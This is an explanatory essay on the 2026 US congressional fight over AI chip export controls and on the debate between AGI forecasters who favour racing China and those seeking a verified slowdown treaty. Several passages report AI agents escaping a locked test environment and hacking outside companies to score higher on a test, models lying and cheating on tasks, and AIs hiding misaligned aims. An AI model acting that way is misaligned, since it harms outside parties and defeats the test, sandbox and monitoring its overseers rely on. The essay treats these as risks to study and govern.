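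The Chip Security Act, sponsored in the Senate by Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, targets smuggling. It would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and exporters would have to tell the government if a chip had been diverted or tampered with, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The final version would let the Commerce Department accept inventory monitoring instead of tracking. This is probably the easiest of the four bills to vote for, since it doesn't forbid any legal sales, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version 42 to 0. Nvidia and other companies had objected that the tracking technology was untested. But on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some of its cloud customers abroad to run Nvidia's monitoring software, which weakens that objection.

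The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. If China could buy enough of them, it could eventually produce its own chips, and the other bills would matter much less. Two of the main suppliers are ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, so American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, which would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they didn't, Washington would apply its own licensing rules directly to their companies. An earlier version of the bill banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but in late negotiations lawmakers changed it to allow this work with American permission.

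| Bill | Lead sponsors | Furthest vote or step before the final defence bill | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI | Jim Banks (R) | Passed the Senate, October 2025 | Leaders dropped it from the 2025 defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH | Brian Mast (R) in the House; Banks in the Senate | House Foreign Affairs, 42 to 2, January 2026 | Leaders agreed to attach it to the 2026 defence bill |
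| Chip Security | Tom Cotton (R) in the Senate | House Foreign Affairs, 42 to 0, March 2026 | Leaders agreed to attach it |
| MATCH | Pete Ricketts (R), Jim Risch (R), Chuck Schumer (D) and Andy Kim (D) in the Senate | Senate leaders agreed to add it to their defence bill | Leaders agreed to attach it |

### How much power would Congress get?

The OVERWATCH review is modeled on the Arms Export Control Act, which since 1976 has required presidents to notify Congress before approving major weapons sales. Congress can then stop a sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval.

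Like an ordinary bill, a joint resolution has to pass both chambers, and the president can then sign or veto it. A president who has just approved a sale will presumably veto a resolution against it. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators if everyone votes. The president can therefore sustain the veto with either 146 representatives or 34 senators. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2026, so even if every other senator opposed a sale, twenty Republicans would have had to vote to override a president of their own party.

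Members of Congress have introduced about 300 of these resolutions on arms sales, and none has ever stopped a sale, according to Khawam. Voting for a procedure is much easier than voting against a particular deal that the president has personally approved, so the committee vote on OVERWATCH may not mean that chips would be different, even though 42 of 45 members (93%) supported it, far above two thirds.

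The arms-sales process gives Congress some power, mostly before the official 30 days begin. By custom, the State Department first shows proposed sales to the committees in private. If a committee's chair or senior minority member places a "hold", the department generally won't send the formal notice until it has dealt with that member's concerns. Commerce might not adopt the same custom for chips, but if it did, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, could delay a sale to China without winning a vote.

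The ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would be law, so a president who wanted to sell them there would have to persuade both chambers to change it. If Congress did nothing, the chips would stay out of China. In the January version, the ban was to last at least two years. The version in the defence bill would last at least 18 months, which means until at least June 2028 if it began in December 2026.

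However, Trump has repeatedly backed keeping Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin chips from China, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *Congress Moves to Tighten Limits on AI Chip Sales to China* (2026, in Arabic). The bill would therefore restrict him most on chips he already opposes selling to China, and he would probably win on the H200, where he and Congress disagree. This may be part of why so many Republicans could support the bill. It would be a much more direct rebuke to him if the final text keeps the clause cancelling existing licences.

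### Getting into the defence bill

Congress has passed the NDAA, the annual defence bill, every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of many other measures try to attach them to it. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three of the chip bills, and Beijing complained that the bills threatened global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

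The defence bill (the NDAA) then stalled. The House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, and Senate Democrats blocked theirs, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The Democrats objected to Trump's war in Iran, and House Republicans had also arranged to tie the bill to stricter voter-identification rules. A member's vote on the NDAA is therefore very weak evidence of their views on chips, and the committee votes are much better evidence.

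The bill was stalled until after the November elections, and Democrats used the wait to attack the president. When Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Schumer, Warren and Kim held a news conference to demand votes on the chip bills. Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law, and said that Nvidia's Jensen Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table". A White House spokesman replied that the same Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while the Biden administration let critical technology leave the country. Despite this public quarrel, the two parties largely agreed on the bills, and Republicans had already consented to putting them in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill.

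In November, Huang resigned after reports of a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed. The US government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, of helping China obtain restricted chips. American authorities also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters that he favoured limiting China's access to chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress", according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times.

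The administration also acted, though it did not go nearly as far. According to Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026), Commerce's rule on renting chips to Chinese companies was the first policy response to the scandal. Days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", and PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that he saw no need for more. Nvidia reinstated Huang after eleven days. According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), he later disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the company's board.

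None of this protected Huang when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Ricketts questioned his credibility and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors. Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance, not naivety. Banks complained that Nvidia had put $5 million and dozens of lobbyists into fighting the GAIN AI Act. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

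Shortly before the hearing began, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so the sponsors needed only his consent.

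The bills were still not law on 4 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that leaders might release the text of the defence bill "as soon as this week". Both chambers then have to pass it and Trump has to sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65%. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wants the military spending and money for the Iran war. West is probably right, but Trump vetoed an earlier defence bill in December 2020, and Congress had to override him.

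### Did the scandal do it?

The dates don't really support the idea that an affair changed American chip policy. Both lopsided committee votes came at least seven months before Huang resigned, and Republican senators had agreed to the defence-bill amendments by September. Warren similarly said at the hearing that the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with".

The scandal probably mattered most at the last step. The GAIN AI Act had passed the whole Senate in 2025, which none of the later bills had done on its own by December 2026, but leaders still dropped it when they negotiated the final text. The White House can do a lot to stop a measure at that stage, because a few leaders can remove it without a public vote. After November, anyone who quietly removed the chip bills would have seemed to be doing Nvidia a favour. The scandal could have that effect without changing many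 minds about China.

### What party explains

Democrats mostly attacked Trump's chip sales, as partisanship would predict, but Republicans Mast, Banks, Cotton and Ricketts led the effort to restrain their own president's policy. In December 2025, The Jerusalem Post called Ricketts's earlier bill with the Democrats "a rare effort led in part by Trump's own party". By December 2026, the Republican Speaker and the chairman of Senate Banking also supported limits.

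Party loyalty does help explain when Republicans spoke up. In September 2025, Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* described John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, as the one China hawk still trying to influence the White House in public. Republicans also tended to avoid blaming the president. They could blame Huang, Lutnick or the smugglers instead, and present their bills as oversight. Scott, for example, warned that "profit will never come before patriotism", which rebukes a company rather than Trump.

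Many Republicans were committed to being tough on China long before they took any position on chips. Supporting OVERWATCH lets them honor that commitment at little political risk, since the bill bans chips that Trump says he won't sell and leaves him a veto over most of the rest. They also have an institutional motive, because the bill would give Mast's own committee notice of sales that the administration now settles with companies in private. Opponents appealed to party loyalty, and some conservative influencers presented the bill as a Democratic scheme, but almost every Republican on the committee voted for it.

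Democrats had an even easier choice. Chip controls let them accuse Trump of weakness on national security, an accusation Republicans more often make against them, and Xi's visit gave them an audience for it. The issue also appeals to Democrats who distrust big companies. Warren complains that a billionaire is shaping national policy for his own profit, an objection that doesn't depend on AI becoming much more capable.

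Democrats supported chip controls before Trump loosened them. The Biden administration imposed the sweeping controls in 2022 and kept tightening them, so opposition to Trump probably explains how loudly Democrats talk about the controls better than it explains why they support them. But Schumer overstates the contrast between Trump and every earlier president, because the Biden administration also allowed Nvidia to sell certain chips in China.

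The coalition works because its members don't have to agree on a reason. Banks can vote to put American buyers first, Mast to weaken China's military, and Warren to stop Nvidia from writing its own rules. Members can join them whether they expect AGI in 2028 or think it's science fiction. The votes are therefore good evidence that people can support chip controls without expecting AGI soon, but poor evidence of what any particular member believes.

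## Why do some people who expect AGI soon refuse to race China?

Most people who expect AGI soon and refuse to race China for it think neither country would win. They believe nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so whichever country builds one first will lose control of it, and Americans will fare no better if that country is the US. They want the US and China to stop or slow down together.

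### How short are their timelines?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for *AI 2027*. In that 2025 scenario, superintelligence leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid 2028. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he gave the end of 2028 as his median for AI that does all AI research without human help. By November the AI Futures Project expected an *intelligence explosion* in 2027, with AIs doing the research that produces better AIs.

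Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They write that another few years of progress like the last five might take AI well beyond human level. They cite independent forecasts that AI research will be automated between 2028 and 2033, but give no date of their own. Their case requires only a serious chance that AI will reach a dangerous level soon. Since nobody can predict when that will happen, they would rather stop too early than too late.

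Supporters of campaign groups are weaker counterexamples than Kokotajlo, because people can sign a statement or join a protest without having any forecast, and some of them may object to superintelligence whenever it comes. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, and more than 50,000 people endorsed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in 2023, wants an international pause on the most powerful models.

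Staff at the leading AI companies have also called for a way to slow down. On 28 July 2026 they published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and 1,324 by early August (Willison). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to control the pace of automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They based this request on a short timeline, writing that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research" (text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

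Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, but didn't ask for one immediately. Signing therefore isn't the same as refusing to race. Amodei signed but still opposes selling chips to China, because he wants both a way to slow the race and an American lead in it. Some other signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Jacob Coxon later left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Gao and Coxon are good counterexamples to the idea that people who expect AGI soon want to race China.

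### Why winning wouldn't help

Developers train an AI by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more until it behaves as they want on the tasks they give it, rather than by writing in its goals. Nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave in new situations. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still can't reliably stop their models from lying to users or cheating on tasks. The researchers expect a system much smarter than its makers to be far harder to correct.

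The worry became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, by the company's own account, escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Pachocki later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). These admissions carry weight because they come from people who build the systems. They show that control is poor today but don't rule out improvement.

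Whether AI safety improves in time depends on the pace of development. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that some failures stay hidden until it's too late to fix them, because a clever, misaligned AI might conceal its aims while its makers can still switch it off. Ordinary trial and error works badly on such failures. Developers may have to stop several times and redo a training run with a different design. They may also have to spend extra time or computing power on making an AI safer but no more capable, which he calls a "safety tax". A company three months ahead of its rival can't do much of either without losing its lead. Kokotajlo thinks three months is absurdly short, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough with only human researchers.

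Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on their makers. If that's right, the winner of the race builds something it can't control, and it hardly matters which country wins. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which are far less dangerous to the country that owns them.

He also has an argument for Americans who expect superintelligence to be easy to control. Nuclear weapons are of little use to a president against domestic opponents, but an obedient superintelligence would be very useful. Scher and colleagues suggest that one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. Most Americans could therefore be worse off even if America won the race.

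On this argument, the United States gains from a mutual halt even though it's ahead. Scher and his colleagues at MIRI admit that their treaty would give up the American lead. They think this is worth it because a 10% chance of human extinction is far above the risk that governments accept from, for example, nuclear power stations. But Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25% and still wants America to stay ahead, so believing the risk is that high doesn't by itself lead people to support a halt.

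In MIRI's argument, a country that goes ahead alone and builds an uncontrollable superintelligence brings about a disaster, so nobody who believed the argument would want to cheat on a deal. Axios's description of the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, therefore doesn't quite fit. But some players don't believe MIRI's argument, and those who do can't be sure that their rivals believe it. For this reason, much of both detailed proposals for a deal is about verification.

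### MIRI's treaty to stop

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council from the start. They would try to bring in nearly every other country. The treaty would limit the number of *floating-point operations*, or arithmetic steps, used to train a model. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

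Under the ban, nobody could train a new general model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep developing specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

To check compliance, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and monitor nearly all of them. Intelligence agencies and police would look for the chips using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to confirm that owners were running existing models and not training new ones. Tamper-resistant hardware might later do some of this checking. Nobody could keep more than sixteen Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the limit would have allowed the sixteen that the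 Chinese military laboratory asked for that May.

Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so counting chips isn't enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, which is low enough to escape monitoring completely. The *transformer* design behind modern language models cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances general AI or would help people evade verification. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could enforce the ban by interviewing them, protecting whistleblowers and using spies.

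The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a few people working on an idea don't use enough electricity to be noticed. Enforcement has also become harder in the past year. OpenAI now says it has built an "automated research intern", so a forbidden project might soon need far fewer people than MIRI's staff assumed. They anticipated part of this problem, writing that once existing AIs can do much of the work of AI development, a treaty has to control how people use models as well as how they train them. That requires more invasive checks than the draft contains.

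States that refused to join would face export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. If one of them was working towards superintelligence, coalition members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and his colleagues compare these means to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements, so they could presumably include sabotage or force. Enforcing the treaty might therefore start a war, particularly if the country that refused had nuclear weapons.

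### Kokotajlo's treaty to slow down

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, which presents a recommendation as a story. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. In the story, the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" and it arrives in 2040.

"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and Plan A describes a world of rapid change. By the mid-2030s, AIs are as good as the best human experts, the economy is roughly doubling every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. The government supports everyone else with a dividend.

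Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how it works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training models there, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time until AIs reach the level of top human experts. Researchers then use enormous numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, in data centres the AIs can't escape, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them.

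Companies would also have to publish how they train their AIs. Kokotajlo wants transparency about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a finished model (Axios' *First look*). Experts, rivals and foreign governments could then look for dangerous work as it happened. He thinks this is safer than monthly audits, since a company might rush reckless work between visits or disguise it as harmless research.

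Plan A also prepares for the possibility that the deal fails. The world would keep building data centres during a slowdown, so if the race resumed it would go much faster than before. Plan A would therefore let each country destroy the other's *new* computing power. The chips might need a regular code from the rival country to keep working. Or America might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them without bombing a capital city.

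| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring from 10²² | Continues in licensed data centres, under a shared and rising ceiling |
| AI research | Ban on work that advances general AI or weakens verification | Continues at a slower pace, in public |
| New chips | Tracking from the factory; use in monitored facilities | Large expansion, with a way for the rival to destroy them |
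| Main checks | Inspectors, chip monitoring, intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers | Mutual audits, monitoring devices, public research logs |
| Countries outside | Export controls, sanctions, then stronger measures | Offer of data centres, AI access and a share of the wealth |
| Superintelligence | Only after strict safety conditions, possibly decades away | Around 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved |

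### Could China cheat?

An AI data centre large enough to matter can use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so it is hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave China with about one hidden chip for every 66 declared ones. Kokotajlo's team calculated that if the Chinese Communist Party built a secret project with smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station, the project would take more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

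Kokotajlo has another reply to people who think even a small secret project could succeed quickly. He told 80,000 Hours that if a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the giant open data centres could do it in months, which would make the present race even more dangerous than he thought. He's right about that, but if small clusters are enough, the treaty is also less likely to work.

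Plan A's openness also helps cheats, because a secret project can read the published research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that somebody will probably discover and publish a far more efficient algorithm, and proposed criminal penalties for spreading such ideas. Kokotajlo answered that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them if there were the political will. Another commenter warned that keeping the algorithm secret between Washington and Beijing would let each run it without the other finding out.

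The threat to destroy data centres may not deter anyone either. Tom Davidson, a researcher who reviewed the idea, pointed out that a country that destroys its rival's chips can expect to lose its own, and by then a large part of its economy would run on them. It might therefore let the rival cheat, and the extra chips would make the resulting race faster. Davidson would limit new chips and let software improve. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable alternative, but he prefers to let hardware grow because governments can destroy chips but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm.

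His own biggest fear is that regulators will openly approve something dangerous. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

### Would China agree?

According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Kokotajlo partly agrees, because he thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control seriously and probably believe time is on their side. He thinks they won't want a deal as long as they hold both views.

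He thinks the Chinese might change their minds if more incidents like OpenAI's escaped agents frightened them, or if they realised that America's advantage in computing power will keep them behind, which would make an agreed tie better than losing. He guesses that the United States will be more reluctant than China, because the country in the lead finds it easiest to believe that everything is fine.

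Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher who testified to a House committee, thinks, like Rinehart, that AGI isn't Beijing's goal. If they are right, Bessent's fear looks exaggerated, and Beijing would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence. But it would also have little reason to let American inspectors into its data centres to verify that promise.

Kokotajlo's group has run about a hundred war games about the arrival of superintelligence. In quite a few of them, the players for the United States and China agreed to unplug their data centres, usually after an AI had already gone rogue. Players lose nothing by unplugging an imaginary data centre, so this is weak evidence about real governments. His better example is the Trump administration, which went from opposing almost all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models. Governments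 can clearly change course fast when they are scared. Neither he nor MIRI's staff predict that this administration will, and Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%.

### Stop, slow down or go first?

People in this camp disagree about how much AI development to allow and for how long. The commenter who wanted to criminalise the spread of ideas comes close to supporting an unconditional ban. He would dissolve the labs and make it illegal to found new ones, pay AI researchers or train as one.

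The Statement on Superintelligence is milder than MIRI's treaty. Its signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The public could therefore refuse a superintelligence that every scientist thought was safe. Scher and colleagues present the treaty as one way to carry out the statement, but the treaty would stop development earlier, before AGI could automate AI research.

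Critics worry that limits like these would become permanent. MIRI's conditions for lifting the halt include an alignment field with years of success behind it and a consensus that its methods will work on superintelligence. Neither condition has a date, and a government that wanted to keep monitoring computers and researchers would have no reason to hurry. MIRI's staff accept that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they think a handful of people in control of a superintelligence would be worse. Safeguards such as shared control and narrow legal powers might help, but only if the same governments respected them.

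Plan A raises the opposite concern, that a halt would not last. Alexander cites the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years, and New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. If the agreement will probably collapse anyway, he argues, the United States and China should use the time to solve alignment and finish within a decade or two. That is the main reason Plan A allows progress to continue, although it also lets the pause at expert-level AI go on indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

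Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that this would work. He expects people who use AIs to help with alignment research to reach wrong answers, and to push ahead when they should back off. He still thinks that trying Plan A could produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to shut everything down, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Kokotajlo has said that a shutdown "might even be better" than his plan. He and Soares disagree mainly about which agreement would last.

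Another dispute is over whether America should wait for China before slowing its own AI development. Scher and his colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Since publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo has come to think that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He suggests making the leading companies cut the share of computing power they use for research and training from perhaps half to 20%, and use the other 80% to serve customers. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50%. He argues that slowing America would slow China too, because Chinese labs copy American ideas, train on the outputs of American models and probably benefit from espionage.

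Both claims could be true, since a follower can catch up with a leader that stops and then have no one left to copy. But Kimi K3's benchmark results that same July suggest Chinese labs might manage reasonably well on their own.

Timelines still matter to this position. Mowshowitz says that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose Plan A, because its sacrifices would achieve nothing. Alexander likewise writes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, then he is wrong about everything. Someone who shared Kokotajlo's fears about alignment but expected AGI in 2080 would see little need for an emergency deal with Beijing. Kokotajlo's argument against racing therefore depends heavily on his short timeline.

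### Why many of them want to track chips

Neither treaty works unless governments know where the chips are, so people who want a deal with China have a reason to support some of the same measures as people who want to beat China.

Chip smuggling is a particular problem for those who want a deal with China. Kokotajlo asks what would happen if both countries sincerely wanted a deal, but China couldn't account for thousands of chips that private companies had smuggled in. Beijing would swear it didn't know where they were, Washington would suspect a secret project, and the deal would fail. For such a deal, China's ability to find the chips matters more than America's. The Chip Security Act should reduce smuggling, but it would help only partly because exporters would report missing chips to Washington, not Beijing.

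He has no strong opinion on export controls, except that America should either enforce them or repeal them. He thinks they have probably made cooperation less likely, partly because they encourage smuggling. But they also help keep China behind in computing power, and he thinks recognizing that it can't catch up is one of the two things that might lead China to negotiate.

People in this camp agree on not racing China but disagree on whether to deny it chips. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* pairs investment in verification technology with efforts to extend the American lead, to buy time for managing the risks and give Washington more leverage in negotiations. Under MIRI's treaty, China would help enforce export controls against countries that stayed outside. AlesZiegler would ease the controls on China now. A law that let China buy registered chips for declared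 data centres might suit someone preparing for a treaty, but Pottinger would strongly oppose it.

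## Why do people who agree that AGI is near disagree about racing?

Dario Amodei and Daniel Kokotajlo both expect extremely capable AI within a few years, but Amodei wants America to stay ahead of China, while Kokotajlo wants the two countries to slow down together. Their timelines are too similar to explain this disagreement. In November 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, forecast that AI would take over AI research in 2027. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that another year or two of current trends would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AIs that each outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

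### The case for staying ahead

Amodei set out his strategy in a 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace". According to Transformer, he called it the *entente* and credited a draft from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the kind of advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed that year.

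Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument more urgently the same year in "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize its importance, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted America to spend a trillion dollars on computing power and energy. His forecast has held up well, since it is close to the one the AI Futures Project made more than two years later.

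Both men think AI could give one country a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that the leader can dominate everyone else and stop them from catching up. Because AI helps to build better AI, a small lead might grow with each generation. The leader could use its AIs to design weapons, plan military campaigns and break into its rivals' computers. Amodei suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

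An obvious objection is that a country losing the race could still threaten to destroy the winner with nuclear weapons. Amodei answers in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. He admits that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

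In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal lead in AI models turns into military domination, and why factories, energy, minerals and alliances would stop mattering. He also asks why anyone should assume America would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. Amodei's argument has a weakness here, because the three-year gap in his comparison is several times the current American lead, and China's leaders might attack before they lost their nuclear deterrent.

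Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In the first, America tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. In the second, America does neither. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China's government and companies put them to use faster, and Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

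Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the first future. The paper gives some evidence that this future is achievable, including a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But neither future includes an AI escaping its makers' control or an agreement between America and China to slow down. Comparing them therefore shows why Anthropic prefers a wide American lead to a narrow one, without showing that leading is better than a deal.

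### Tegmark's suicide race

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called the entente a delusion. He argued that if America scales up quickly, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety to win. He also argued that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever wins will probably lose control of it. He called this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either finishes.

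He wrote that it is irrelevant to his argument when exactly AGI arrives. What matters is whether it arrives before anyone can control it.

Tegmark's alternative was to go "full steam ahead" with *tool AI*, which he defined as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Developers would have to prove that a system was safe before releasing it, as drug companies do, and would need permission even to develop the most dangerous systems. He pointed out that regulators want the risk of a nuclear meltdown to be below 0.0001% a year, and thought AGI should need a numerical guarantee too. In his view, America and China would each adopt such rules without a treaty, because neither government wants a company to build something that overthrows it. They could then press other countries to do the same.

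Some readers who replied to him on the forum LessWrong said his definition of tool AI assumes what he needs to show. One of them pointed out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is easy to control because it does only one thing, but people also want general assistants, and it isn't obvious how risky those would be. The same reader noted that a government could enforce safety standards for consumer products while secretly building AGI for its army. Its leaders might accept some chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was defeat.

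Another reader suggested that people might race because they think AGI is dangerous. They could believe they can study it safely in a sealed laboratory, and want to see how dangerous it is before their enemies have it. Telling them that AGI is more dangerous than they thought would make them race harder, unless they also came to believe it would escape the laboratory. OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment in July 2026, which should make this kind of racing less attractive.

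Tegmark's claim that companies would learn to build AGI before they learned to control it looks stronger now than it did in 2024, given what the labs' own safety researchers say. His claim that an American race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one looks weaker. American companies have raced for two more years, but Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise its computing power, as a serious state-led AGI project would require. This also seems to count against Aschenbrenner's prediction that Beijing would start to take AGI seriously.

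The most useful reply to Tegmark came from a reader who granted that the risk of an AI takeover might be substantial but argued that racing could still be rational. The reader said this depends on how likely a takeover is, how bad it would be if China got a controllable AGI first, and whether China would race even if America didn't. The reader complained that Tegmark had made no progress on these questions.

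### How likely are we to lose control?

In January, Amodei called misalignment a real risk but denied that it was inevitable, or even probable from first principles. Pessimists argue that an AI trained to pursue many different goals will learn to seek power, because power helps with almost all of them. Amodei replied that tidy arguments about AI behaviour have often turned out wrong. His researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from human writing and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. But he worried that some of those personalities could be destructive.

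By September Amodei was more worried, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that companies must slow down the improvement of their models. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could take over much of the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

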